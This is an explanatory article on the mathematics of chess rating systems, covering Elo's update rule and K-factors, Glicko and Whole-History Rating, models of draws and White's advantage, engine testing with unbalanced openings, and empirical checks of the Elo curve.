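FIDE's current table is Elo's, based on the normal distribution. FIDE's programs may have used the logistic formula in the 1980s, but if so, the change did not last. The 2003 edition of FIDE's handbook derives the ratings from the normal distribution, gives the logistic formula as "a close approximation" to the tables, and requires officials to use the tables as printed. Glickman's guide lists FIDE among the organisations that use the logistic model, but clp corrects this by citing Elo's tables in the 2022 regulations.

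Reports on the rule change that followed Hikaru Nakamura's wins in 2025 also fit the normal table. In ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas explains that treating gaps above 400 points as 400 kept expected scores between 8% and 92%, where the logistic curve would have given limits of 9% and 91%. According to Chess.com's *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), a top player's expected score now reaches 100% once the gap exceeds 735 points, so a win earns nothing. For a player rated 2800 who beats one rated 2000, Elo's logistic table would instead give an expected score of 99% and a gain of 0.1 points.

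The figure of 735 is also a clue to how Elo made the table. With a standard deviation of 282.84, expected scores would round up to 100% from a gap of 729. Sextus Empiricus, another contributor to Cross Validated, compared Elo's 1967 table with three candidate curves and found that it matched a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2000/7, or 285.7, to within about a point. Elo had apparently replaced √2 with 10/7, which is about 1% too large. FIDE's table still contains this approximation, though it hardly affects anyone's rating.

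### What is derived and what is assumed

The normal curve follows from assuming that performances are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and the logistic curve follows from assuming that odds multiply. Neither assumption is a theorem. In the University at Buffalo notes, a self-described mathematical Platonist calls the logistic formula "divinely ordained", but its appeal comes from its simplicity, and chess results may not follow a simple formula.

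Showing that a curve is wrong takes at least three players. Some rating difference will always reproduce the score between two players, but with a third player, the rating differences for the three pairs can fail to add up.

Elo came to regard the normal distribution as unnecessary. He wrote that one could start with the rule for correcting ratings and any reasonable curve, and continued use would spread the ratings out until their differences matched that curve as well as they could. If a federation switched curves, its ratings would therefore adjust, mostly at wide gaps, and its predictions for ordinary pairings would barely change. This makes the system robust, but it also means that decades of satisfactory predictions between players of similar strength are poor evidence for either account of why the stronger player sometimes loses.

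## How ratings are calculated from results

Whichever curve a federation uses, it updates ratings with the rule R' = R + K(S - E), where R is the old rating, R' the new rating, K a factor that scales the change, S the actual score and E the expected score. Elo presented the rule as an average of old and new results. Statisticians later recognised it as a search for the ratings that make the results most probable.

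### The first rating

The rule corrects an old rating, and a newcomer has none. Elo instead gave newcomers a performance rating, which is the average rating of their opponents plus the rating difference for their percentage score. Established players have performance ratings too. At Wijk aan Zee, Lajos Portisch scored 70% against opponents with an average rating of 2527. Elo's table gives a difference of 149 points for 70%, so his performance rating was 2676.

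This method fails for newcomers who win every game, because no finite rating difference gives an expected score of exactly 100%. It is also unreliable after only a few games, and Elo treated a rating as established only after about 30. If the opponents' ratings are more than 600 points apart, averaging them causes a further error, because expected score does not change linearly with rating difference. Elo corrected for this by finding, through repeated trial, the rating at which the player's expected score equals the actual one.

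### An average of old and new results

Suppose a player's rating R rests on M games. The player then plays N more, with a performance rating of P. The natural way to combine the two numbers is to weight each by its games:

R' = (M × R + N × P) / (M + N) = R + (P - R) × N / (M + N)

The straight-line approximation turns this average into Elo's rule. On that line, each percentage point of score is worth eight rating points, so a player who scores S instead of E in N games has performed 800 × (S - E)/N points above the old rating. Putting this in place of P - R gives

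R' = R + 800/(M + N) × (S - E)

K is therefore 800 divided by the total number of games, so K = 10 corresponds to 80 games and K = 32 to 25. For Portisch, K = 10 means that his 15 new games are averaged with 65 old ones. The average is 2635 + 41 × 15/80 = 2642.7, within a point of the 2643.4 the rule itself gives.

Elo kept K constant, so old results gradually lose weight. If M kept growing instead, K would shrink towards zero and the rating would become a career average. In Elo's day, FIDE used K = 10, for experienced masters who played long events. The American federation used 32, because its members varied more in strength and mostly played weekend tournaments of six rounds or fewer. FIDE now uses 40 for newcomers and for juniors rated under 2300, 20 for most other players, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. The American federation now calculates K from a formula much like the one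 above, so players with little experience have a higher K.

### A step towards the most probable ratings

The other way to derive the rule starts from the Bradley-Terry model and maximum likelihood, the method Zermelo used to fit it. After each game, a federation can move the two players' ratings a small step in the direction that makes the result more probable, instead of recalculating every rating.

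For a game without draws, S is 1 or 0, and the logarithm of the result's probability is

L = S × ln(E) + (1 - S) × ln(1 - E)

To see how L changes with a player's rating:

1. Let s stand for 400/ln(10), or 173.7 rating points. Raising the rating by one point raises E by E(1 - E)/s.
2. Raising E by a small amount raises L by (S - E)/(E(1 - E)) times that amount.
3. When we multiply the two, E(1 - E) cancels, and the slope of L is (S - E)/s.

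The slope is proportional to S - E, the same quantity that Elo's rule multiplies by K. The opponent's slope has the same size and the opposite sign, so with equal K-factors one player loses exactly what the other gains. Statisticians call this method stochastic gradient ascent because each step moves the ratings up the slope calculated from one randomly arriving result.

*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the cancellation happens only for the logistic curve. With the normal curve that FIDE uses, the slope contains an extra factor. For the same surprise S - E, a true gradient step would be about 27% larger at a gap of 400 points than between equally rated players, but FIDE's rule makes the two steps equal. Szczecinski does not consider the discrepancy critical, because steps based on single games are rough anyway.

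### Where ratings settle

Suppose a player whose true strength is 1700 has a rating of 1600 and plays only opponents correctly rated at 1600. The player scores 64%, but the formula predicts 50%, so the player gains an average of 0.14 × K points per game, or 1.4 points with K = 10. When the player's rating reaches 1650, the formula predicts 57% and the average gain is half as large, and at 1700 the prediction matches the player's results and the average gain is zero.

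Individual results keep moving a player's rating up and down, but the pattern of these fluctuations eventually settles. The average rating change is then zero. Since each change is K(S - E), the player's average expected score must equal their average actual score. Cortez and Tossounian (2024) prove this formally in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*. The two averages are taken over all opponents together, so a player who does better than predicted against strong opponents and worse against weak ones can still have a rating that is stable on average.

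Because ratings fluctuate, the average rating gap between two players must be slightly wider than the true gap for predicted scores to be accurate on average. Suppose the true gap is 200 points, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 76%, and the rating gap fluctuates evenly around 200. The curve flattens as the gap widens, so an extra 50 points add less to the expected score than a missing 50 points take away. The average prediction is then below 76%, and the rating gap has to widen until the average is right. If the players' rating errors are independent, the excess is roughly 8 points with K = 32 and less than 3 with K = 10. Cortez and Tossounian used a step equivalent to a K of about 350 to make the bias easy to see in a simulation.

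### What K costs

A high K lets ratings follow real changes in strength quickly, but also makes them react more to luck. The simplest case to calculate is a player who meets correctly rated opponents of equal strength, with no draws. Let x be the error in the player's rating.

1. Near a gap of zero, the curve's slope is 1/(4s), or 0.144 percentage points of score per rating point. An error of x therefore makes the expected score 1/2 + x/(4s).
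2. After one game, the new error is x + K(S - 1/2 - x/(4s)). The old error has shrunk by a fraction K/(4s), and the game has added a random amount K(S - 1/2), which is plus or minus K/2.
3. Because each game removes a fraction K/(4s) of the remaining error, about 63% of the original error has gone after 4s/K games.
4. Once the fluctuations have settled, each game adds as much variance as it removes. It adds K²/4, the square of K/2, and removes about 2 × K/(4s) of the existing variance V. Setting these equal gives V = Ks/2.

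The random error is the square root of V:

| K | Typical random error | Games to absorb 63% of a change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | 70 |
| 20 | 42 points | 35 |
| 32 | 53 points | 22 |
| 40 | 59 points | 17 |

To halve the random error in its ratings, a federation has to make them respond four times more slowly to changes in strength. With K = 10, the rating of an amateur who plays 35 rated games a year takes two years to reflect 63% of such a change.

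Szczecinski gives the same formulas and checks them by simulating 30 players who met at random. In the simulation, the opponents' ratings also fluctuated, which the derivation ignores. With K averaging 20, the formula and the simulation both gave a random error of 42 points. With K = 60, the formula gave 72 points and the simulation gave 76.

Draws make results less variable. If half the games are drawn, the random error with K = 10 falls from 30 points to 21, but the number of games needed stays the same. Unequal opponents leave the random error unchanged, but results against them carry less information. A player with K = 10 therefore needs about 210 games instead of 70 against opponents 400 points away.

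The rating of a steadily improving player always lags behind their strength. If a junior gains two points of strength per game, the lag is roughly 140 points with K = 10 and 35 with K = 40. This is a good reason for FIDE to give juniors a higher K.

The best K depends on how fast a player's strength changes. If strength moves up or down at random by a typical amount w in each game, this adds 2sw²/K to the variance of the rating error. The total variance, Ks/2 + 2sw²/K, is smallest when K = 2w. K = 10 is ideal for a player whose strength typically shifts by 5 points per game, or 50 points over a hundred games. K = 32 suits a player who shifts by 160 points over a hundred games, which is probably more typical of a beginner than a grandmaster.

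A federation can also choose K by testing values on past results. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) tunes K together with the numbers of games after which a player moves to a different K. It keeps the 400 in the formula fixed because it only sets the unit. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) uses individual moves as well as the result to try to reduce the conflict between speed and stability. On a large set of real games, its ratings responded to changes significantly faster than Elo ratings and stayed close to Elo ratings in the long run.

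### What mathematicians have proved

Mathematicians began to study Elo's rule closely only in the last decade or so. In 2017 David Aldous called it a neglected topic in applied probability and proved that fluctuations in the ratings settle into a stable pattern.

*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) proves that Elo ratings, averaged over a long enough period, come close to the players' true strengths. The proof relies on strict assumptions: results follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, strengths never change, pairings are drawn at random with fixed probabilities, no group of players is cut off from the rest, and ratings are capped at a known limit. Under these conditions, Elo's rule learns about as fast, apart from logarithmic factors, as the best known methods that analyse all the games together, even though it uses each game only once.

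Ratings converge faster when the pairings mix the players well. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti simulated two groups of 20 players, with only one possible pairing between the groups. When all 381 possible pairings were equally likely, the groups rarely played each other, so there was little evidence of their relative strength and the ratings converged slowly. The ratings converged much faster when the pairing between the groups was played far more often.

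Cortez and Tossounian removed the cap on ratings, but assumed that every pair of players is equally likely to meet. They proved that the effect of the starting ratings decays exponentially. They also proved that, for small K, the average error is at most a constant times the square root of K, which agrees with the calculation above. A rating could in principle reach any value, but the probability of extreme values falls exponentially.

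Neither proof allows players to improve or decline. *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (Zanetti, 2026) extends the earlier work to players whose strengths change, and shows that Elo ratings can follow those strengths if they change slowly enough. The step size that minimises Zanetti's bound grows with the square root of his measure of drift. His model requires pairings that don't depend on ratings, but most chess organisers pair players by rating. He expects the proof to hold when pairings depend somewhat on ratings, provided that a small change in ratings never changes the pairings much.

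These theorems explain why the rule works, but they don't help much in deciding how many games a federation needs. The error bound in the 2024 paper contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of ratings. For a chess pool that spans 2,000 points, this factor is ten billion. Real ratings surely converge much faster than the bound implies, and simulations give a better estimate of how fast.

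### Glicko and uncertain ratings

Elo's rule does not track how reliable each rating is. A win against a newcomer with ten games earns the same number of points as a win against an equally rated veteran with a thousand. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this the Elo system's fundamental weakness.

Glickman's Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, gives each player a second number, the ratings deviation (RD), which is the standard error of the rating. The player's true strength lies within one RD of the rating about two-thirds of the time. The RD falls when the player plays and rises when the player is inactive. The model treats strength as a random walk, which adds a fixed amount to the variance in each period (Glickman, 2025, *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*). If the variance grows by 20 squared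 rating points a day, a player with an RD of 50 who stops playing for a year returns with an RD of 99.

In effect, Glicko calculates a separate K for every game. Against an equal opponent whose rating is precise, K is the square of the player's new RD divided by s:

K = RD² / 173.7

A newcomer with the usual starting RD of 350 has an RD of 247 after one such game, so K is about 350 and a win is worth 175 points. For an established player with an RD of 50, K is about 14. If that player meets the newcomer, K falls to between 9 and 10, because a result against someone of unknown strength is weak evidence of the player's own strength. Under the same formula, Elo's K = 10 corresponds to a player whose RD stays at 42.

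Uncertain ratings should also make predictions more cautious. Suppose two ratings are 200 points apart and each has a standard error of 200. The true gap could easily be 400 points, or zero, or even favour the lower-rated player. Since the curve flattens at wide gaps, the favourable possibilities add less to the favourite's expected score than the unfavourable ones take away. Glicko allows for this by multiplying the rating difference by a factor g:

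g = 1 / √(1 + (RD₁² + RD₂²)/315²)

The figure of 315 points is the standard deviation of the logistic curve, πs/√3. The formula approximates that curve with a normal curve of the same variance, and the uncertainty in the two ratings adds RD₁² + RD₂² to the variance. In the example, g is 1/√(1 + 80,000/99,225), or 0.744. Multiplying the 200-point gap by g reduces it to 149 points, which lowers the expected score from 76% to 70%.

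The same reasoning applies to ordinary Elo ratings, whose errors we can estimate from K. With K = 32, each rating has a random error of 53 points, and the correction lowers the prediction from 76% to about 75%. Szczecinski gives a second reason to shrink the gap. If the players in a pool are close in true strength, a high rating is probably due in part to luck. In his simulation of 30 players, the standard deviation of true strength was only about 120 points. With K = 60, dividing rating differences by 1.45 gave the best predictions, which turns a gap of 200 into 138. With K = 20, the best divisor was 1.13, and the correction hardly improved the predictions.

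The gaps between ratings may need to be widened if the ratings have not yet converged. When everyone starts at the same number, the gaps are too small at first and the predictions too cautious. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams and concluded that the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged.

Glicko-2 adds a third number, the volatility, which measures how erratic a player's strength has been. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, also stores a rating and an uncertainty, but it uses the normal curve and can handle teams and games with more than two sides. Szczecinski and Tihon showed in *Simplified Kalman filter for on-line rating* (2023) that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill are versions of one approximate Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

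### Refitting every past rating

All three systems update only the ratings of players in the latest games, and only from that point on. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* gives an example of the problem this causes. Two newcomers, A and B, play many games, but only against each other. Their results show how they compare, but not how good either of them is. A then plays established opponents and turns out to be much stronger than the starting rating suggested. B must be stronger too, but B's rating doesn't change.

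One method is to recalculate all ratings from recent games, giving older games less weight. A player who returns after a long break may then see a huge jump in their rating because their old games hardly count, while someone who plays constantly may feel that their rating barely moves.

Whole-History Rating gives each player a separate rating for every day on which they played, and estimates all of these ratings together. It looks for the set of ratings that maximises

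(sum of the log-probabilities of all results) - (sum of (change in rating)² / (2w² × days))

The first sum comes from the Bradley-Terry model and rewards ratings that fit the results. The second runs over each player's consecutive playing days and penalises sudden jumps in rating, where w² is the variance added per day. A few imaginary games against a player of fixed rating prevent anyone with a perfect score from getting an infinite rating.

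The resulting ratings use games from both before and after the date being estimated. If a player gets excellent results in June, the player's estimated rating for May also rises, as do the estimates for opponents who scored evenly against that player in May.

Within a player's history, each rating is tied directly only to the ones just before and after it, so the program can adjust the whole history in one step, in time proportional to its length. It goes through the players one by one and repeats until the ratings stop changing. Coulom ran it on 10.8 million games by 213,426 players from KGS, an online Go server. The full calculation took about seven minutes on one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor, and adding a new game took less than a thousandth of a second.

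He then compared several methods on KGS games without a handicap. He tuned each method on 726,648 games from 2000 to May 2005, and counted how often it picked the winner in 2,331,757 later games:

| Method | Winners picked correctly | Computing time, tuning games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo (K = 20) | 55.12% | 0.4 seconds |
| Glicko | 55.52% | 0.7 seconds |
| TrueSkill | 55.54% | 0.4 seconds |
| One fixed rating per player | 55.67% | 89 seconds |
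| Older games count less | 55.70% | 90 seconds |
| Whole-History Rating | 55.79% | 252 seconds |

Whole-History Rating picked 67 more winners than Elo per 10,000 games. All the percentages are low because the server matches players of similar strength, which makes the winner hard to predict. Whole-History Rating's lead over the method that discounts older games is 0.095 percentage points, barely more than the 0.091 that Coulom required for 95% confidence. A 51% favourite and a 90% favourite also count the same in this test, so it cannot show which method gives the most accurate probabilities.

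Giving each player one fixed rating did better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, even though many beginners on the server improved greatly during the test. Coulom suggests that experienced players, whose strength hardly changed, outnumbered these beginners. The best setting for Whole-History Rating also allowed only slow change, about 71 points in a typical year. Coulom acknowledges that using the same w for everyone is inaccurate, since beginners improve faster than experts.

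A chess federation would find the method awkward, however accurate it was, because a player's rating can change when a past opponent does well, and last year's ratings can change too. If a player reached 2500 in March and a later calculation lowered the March rating to 2490, the federation would have to decide whether the player still qualified for the grandmaster title.

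## Draws and White's advantage

The Elo formula predicts a player's average score, which is all a federation needs to update ratings. To forecast the result of a single game, we also need the chance of a draw and an adjustment for who plays White. Statisticians have added both to the Bradley-Terry model.

### Davidson's model of draws

In 1970 the statistician R. R. Davidson gave each possible result a weight. With z = D/400, one way to write a player's weights is

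- win: 10^z
- draw: κ
- loss: 10^(-z)

The probability of a result is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The constant κ (kappa) sets how common draws are. When the players are equal, a win, a draw and a loss have weights of 1, κ and 1, so the probability of a draw is κ/(2 + κ).

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, proved that κ = 2 reproduces the Elo expected score exactly:

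1. With κ = 2, the weights add up to 10^z + 2 + 10^(-z), which equals (10^(z/2) + 10^(-z/2))².
2. Dividing the weight for a win by this sum gives (1/(1 + 10^(-z)))². The expression inside the outer brackets is the Elo expected score E, so the player wins with probability E².
3. In the same way, the player loses with probability (1 - E)². That leaves 2E(1 - E) for draws.
4. The expected score is the probability of a win plus half that of a draw: E² + E(1 - E) = E.

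The probabilities are the same as if each game consisted of two hidden games without draws, where winning both counts as a win and winning one counts as a draw.

For a gap of 200 points, z is 0.5 and the weights for a win, draw and loss are 3.162, 2 and 0.316. The stronger player wins 57.7% of the games, draws 36.5% and loses 5.8%, which gives the usual Elo expected score of 76%. Equally rated players draw half their games.

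This model also justifies Elo's rule for correcting ratings when there are draws. If S = 1/2 for a draw, the logarithm of each result's probability is twice the L we used for games without draws, plus a constant. Its slope is therefore still proportional to S - E, and the factor of two can be included in K.

Elo's expected scores can still be right when equal players don't draw half their games, because different mixes of wins, draws and losses can produce the same score. But the forecasts of wins and draws will be wrong. Szczecinski and Djebbi tested the model on English Premier League football, where about a quarter of games end in draws, and κ = 2 gave particularly poor forecasts. A draw rate of 25% corresponds to a κ of about 0.7. Values near that improved the forecasts, as did calculating ratings with Elo's ordinary rule and using κ = 1 only for the forecasts.

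Changing κ also changes what a rating point means. With κ = 0, a 200-point gap gives odds of 10 to 1 instead of 3.16 to 1. Szczecinski and Tihon point out that this is the Bradley-Terry model on a halved scale. Anyone who changes κ must also change the 400 to keep the scale comparable.

*Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that draws between two players should affect the estimated gap between them. In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the rating gap. If we fit the model to each pair of players separately, a pair with two wins, one loss and no draws gets the same gap as a pair with two wins, one loss and 97 draws. The objection is much weaker when one κ applies to a whole pool, because the fitted ratings then depend on total scores, including draws.

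### The Rao-Kupper model

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper had proposed a different model in 1967. It keeps Elo's picture of competing performances, but a player wins only by outperforming the opponent by more than a threshold of t points. Any smaller difference is a draw. With the logistic curve, the probabilities are

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-(D - t)/400))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D + t)/400))

A threshold of 191 points makes equal players draw half their games, as in Davidson's model with κ = 2. At a gap of 200 points, the two models then differ:

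| Model | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, κ = 2 | 57.7% | 36.5% | 5.8% | 76.0% |
| Rao-Kupper, t = 191 | 51.3% | 39.1% | 9.5% | 70.9% |

Szczecinski and Djebbi note that no value of the threshold in the Rao-Kupper model makes it match the draw model implicit in Elo's rule. They prefer Davidson's model for that reason, and don't claim it fits results better.

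The threshold flattens the curve of expected scores, and a divisor smaller than 400 can make up for this. Milvang's curves for FIDE games are a version of the Rao-Kupper model with a divisor of 370, though he suggests that 320 may suit players around 2600 better. He calls the meaning of this divisor the "mystery" of his work. The flattening probably explains part of it, since stronger players draw more and their games require a wider threshold. It doesn't explain why his best divisor for players around 2100 was above 440.

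### Stronger players draw more

Both models, in their basic form, give equal players the same chance of a draw whether they are beginners or grandmasters. Real draw rates vary a lot. Milvang's curves give these results for equally rated players:

| Rating of both players | White wins | Draw | Black wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| 1800 | 38% | 29% | 32% |
| 2000 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
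| 2200 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| 2400 | 30% | 49% | 21% |

Draws become still more common above 2400. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, an analysis published on Lichess in February 2026, covers ten years of classical games between players rated at least 2500. Equally rated players drew about 60% of their games at 2600 and 67% at 2750. So the 50% draw rate that goes with Elo's rule is about right for strong masters, too high for club players and too low for the elite.

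Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets the draw rate depend on the players' average strength. If θ is a player's rating minus 1500, divided by 173.7, and m is the average θ of the two players, the weights without any advantage for White are

- a win for player 1: e^θ₁
- a win for player 2: e^θ₂
- a draw: e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)m)

When β₁ is zero, this is Davidson's model on a different scale. A positive β₁ makes draws more common as the players get stronger.

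Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. Versions with a constant draw rate fitted the results clearly worse. The estimates, β₀ = -0.471 and β₁ = 0.120, give a draw rate of 24% for two players rated 1500. For two players rated about 1850, the formula gives 28%, close to Milvang's figure for 1800. (The paper prints 49% for this case, but that does not follow from its own formula.)

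In the model, a draw is evidence that both players are strong, so the ratings of two equal players rise slightly when they draw. Elo's rule would leave their ratings unchanged.

### Correspondence chess

Draws are most common in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and are generally allowed to use chess programs. About 95% of games between its top players end in draws. The International Correspondence Chess Federation found that its Elo ratings had stagnated at the top, and asked Glickman for a new system in 2021.

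He fitted his model to 392,658 games. The settings that predicted results best gave two equally rated players a 42% chance of a draw at 1500 and a 95% chance at 2500. But they also raised many players rated 2400 or more above 3000, which the federation's officials thought members would not accept. Draws between top players also hardly changed their ratings, which was the problem the federation had wanted to solve.

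The federation settled on draw rates of 60% and 80% instead, and has used the system since 2023. It chose to understate how often the best players draw so that ratings would look reasonable and move more. Glickman reports that the system's predictions were still good. The player it gave the lower chance of winning won only 14.8% of the decisive games in his test period.

### What the white pieces are worth

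White moves first and scores better on average. The simplest way to include this is to add a constant number of points, a, to White's rating before calculating the expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-(D + a)/400))

Here D is White's rating minus Black's. The same constant shift works in the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models. Statisticians call it an intercept, and *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) notes that it also describes home advantage in sport.

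Sonas (2002), in *The Sonas Rating Formula*, estimated the advantage at 35 points from games played between 1994 and 2001. Berg also found 35 points, in about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000, and the Lichess analysis uses the same figure for players above 2500. With a = 35, White scores 55% against an equal opponent. (Sonas, who replaced the Elo curve with a straight line, gives 54%.)

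The advantage is smaller among weaker players. Milvang measured 19 points in games where the players' ratings averaged 1800, and 36 points where they averaged 2400. In the US Open games, White won 1.2 games for every loss between equal players rated 1500, and 24% of such games are draws, so White's expected score is 53.4%, an advantage of about 24 points. Ignoring draws would give 32 points. In Glickman's estimates, the advantage also grows with strength, but only slightly. This is plausibly because stronger players are better at turning a small initiative into a win.

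Colour noticeably affects the expected score in a single game. Under the basic formula, a player rated 2600 has an expected score of 64% against one rated 2500. Setting a = 35 raises this to 69% with White and lowers it to 59% with Black.

White's advantage almost cancels out over a tournament. In nine games against equal opponents, a player with five Whites and four Blacks should score about 0.05 points more than the basic formula predicts, which adds half a rating point when K = 10. The correspondence federation could have included White's advantage in its new system, but its congress voted against this because of concerns about fairness and how members would interpret the ratings.

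Colour also affects draws. In the Lichess analysis, the draw rate fell to about three-quarters of the rate between equals when White was rated 100 points higher, but hardly changed when Black was rated up to 100 points higher. White's 35-point advantage explains much of this difference. Draws should be most common when White is rated 35 points below Black, because the players' chances are then equal.

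The analysis combines all of these effects in an example. White has a rating of 2600 and Black 2550:

1. Adding 35 points to the gap of 50 gives 85, and an expected score of 62% for White.
2. Players rated 2600 draw 60% of games against equals. For this gap, the draw rate falls to 0.88 of that, or 52.8%.
3. Draws bring White 0.264 points per game. The rest of the expected score must come from wins, so White wins 35.6% of the time.
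4. The remaining 11.6% are losses.

Davidson's model with κ = 2 gives 38% wins, 47% draws and 14% losses for the same expected score.

### How draws shrink rating gaps

Every draw pulls the score towards 50%, and so pulls the measured rating gap towards zero. If d is the share of draws and p is the share of the other games that the stronger player wins, then

score - 1/2 = (1 - d) × (p - 1/2)

Suppose a player wins three games for every loss. The rating gap depends heavily on how many other games are draws:

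| Share of draws | Score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 191 |
| 25% | 69% | 137 |
| 50% | 63% | 89 |
| 75% | 56% | 44 |
| 95% | 51% | 9 |

At the 67% draw rate of players rated 2750, the gap is 58 points. These smaller gaps predict the score correctly and are misleading only if we read them as a measure of how clearly one player is better.

This problem is worst for chess programs, known as engines. Berg found that equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with the highest rates among the strongest engines. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, say that the draw rate between top engines now approaches 100% from balanced openings, especially in longer games. In their example, one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a rating gap of only 60 points. If we ignored the draws,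 the gap would be 391 points.

Some testers ignore draws. Schröder, in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws*, published a rating list in which Stockfish 13 had 1,157 wins and 46 losses. Ignoring draws spreads the engines' ratings out, but discards most of the games between the best engines. It also means that an engine with one win, no losses and 99 draws against a rival would have an infinite rating advantage.

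### Unbalanced openings

Most engine testers prefer to make draws rarer by starting games from positions where White already has a clear advantage. The engines play each position twice, with colours reversed, so the better engine can win with White and hold a draw with Black, scoring 1.5 points out of 2.

Pohl explains in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* that he built his unbalanced opening sets from human openings because many chess enthusiasts did not regard his earlier, constructed positions as real chess. According to *UHO 2022 Openings released*, one of his sets reduced the draw rate in a test from about 90% to 57% and widened the measured rating gap from 26 points to more than 90.

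If White's advantage is too large, White wins both games of a pair and the engines tie 1–1. Pohl notes in *Unbalanced Human Openings released* that such pairs are as bad as draws for separating engines. Michel (2018) recommends in *Drawkiller Openings Project* an advantage that leaves one engine playing for a win and the other for a draw.

It is difficult to get the imbalance right for every opening position. *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* describes a match between two copies of Stockfish, one of which could search twice as many positions per move. The favoured copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122. The post concludes that about a quarter of the 500 openings were too unbalanced for even this advantage to decide the pair of games played from them. One pair is weak evidence against any particular opening, but the overall result suggests that using the set wastes some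 testing time.

The choice of openings also affects whether ratings are comparable. Kaufman (2021) warned in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* that if some testers on a shared list use unbalanced openings and others use normal ones, a top engine's rating will depend on how many of its games used each kind.

### Normalised Elo

Normalised Elo deals with draws by changing the unit of measurement. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, it is

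(score - 1/2) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the result of a single game. Draws bring the score closer to 50%, but they also make results less variable, so σ falls as well.

In the match with 79 draws, σ is 0.213, and the formula gives 0.085/0.213 = 0.40. In a match with the same score but no draws, σ would be 0.493 and the formula would give only 0.17. Both matches imply an ordinary Elo gap of 60 points, but the match with draws is much stronger evidence that the winner is better. The number of games needed for a given level of confidence is inversely proportional to the square of normalised Elo, so the match without draws would need more than five times as many games.

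Stockfish's developers use this unit on Fishtest, the system where they test proposed changes to the engine. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the unit makes the expected length of a test independent of the draw rate and the openings. Fishtest also treats each pair of games as one result with five possible scores, from 0 to 2. This matters when an opening is so unbalanced that White wins both games. Counting those games separately makes the results look highly variable, although every such pair ends 1–1.

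Normalised Elo is less suitable for a rating list because its gaps generally don't add up across several engines, a question Laskos raised in *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span*. This is true even if results follow the Elo formula exactly and there are no draws. In that case, a 200-point Elo gap is 0.61 in normalised Elo, so two such gaps add up to 1.22, but a 400-point gap is 1.42.

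## How closely the curve matches real chess results

We can test the Elo curve by collecting many games with the same rating difference and comparing the favourites' average score with the prediction. In most large collections of chess games since the 1990s, favourites have scored a few percentage points less than the curve predicts. This shortfall is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell whether the error is in the curve or in the ratings.

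### Elo's own tests

Elo wanted people to judge a rating system by its forecasts, not by whether they agreed with its rankings. He began with single events, which were too small to prove much. In 1974 Anatoly Karpov was rated 70 points above Viktor Korchnoi and should have scored 14.4 points in their 24-game match. He scored 12.5, a shortfall of 1.9 points, which is within the standard deviation of about 2.4 points for a match of that length.

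A larger test used the US Open, a twelve-round tournament for players of every level. Elo took 1,514 results from 1973 to 1975 and subtracted each player's expected score from the actual one. The differences closely followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.65 points. Chance alone should produce a standard deviation slightly below 1.73, so Elo saw this as strong support for his system.

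But this test could easily miss a biased curve. If favourites scored four percentage points less than the curve predicts, a player who was the favourite in all twelve rounds would finish only half a point below the predicted score, which is hard to notice when chance moves scores by 1.65 points. Most players in an open tournament also meet both stronger and weaker opponents, so the errors in their predicted scores partly cancel.

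Another of Elo's tests suits the question better. He sorted 4,795 games from open tournaments in Milwaukee between 1961 and 1964 by rating difference, and compared the lower-rated players' scores with the normal curve. Here are his figures in wider bands, from the favourites' side:

| Rating difference | Games | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 836 | 57.9% | 59.6% |
| 101–200 | 1,926 | 70.6% | 68.6% |
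| 201–300 | 1,256 | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| 301–500 | 777 | 88.5% | 88.6% |

Favourites in this pool scored 73.5% overall, close to the 73.8% the curve predicted. Chance would typically move the overall score by about half a percentage point, so it could explain this gap, but a shortfall of three or four points would have been obvious.

### Sonas's straight line

Jeff Sonas got a different answer from 266,000 games played between 1994 and 2001. Favourites were scoring less than Elo's table predicted, and Sonas proposed replacing the table with a straight line:

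White's expected score = 0.5418 + 0.001164 × (White's rating - Black's rating)

He cut the line off where White was 390 points ahead or 460 behind, close to scores of 100% and 0%. Averaged over both colours, the line gives the favourite an expected score of 61.6% at a gap of 100 points and 73.3% at 200, compared with 64% and 76% in Elo's table.

The difference between the Elo table and actual results lowers the ratings of players who usually meet weaker opponents. A player rated 2600 who scores 12.5 out of 20 against opponents rated 2500 has done slightly better than favourites normally do, but loses 3 points because the expected score in the table is 12.8. Sonas estimated that this bias lowered Garry Kasparov's rating by about 15 points in 2000.

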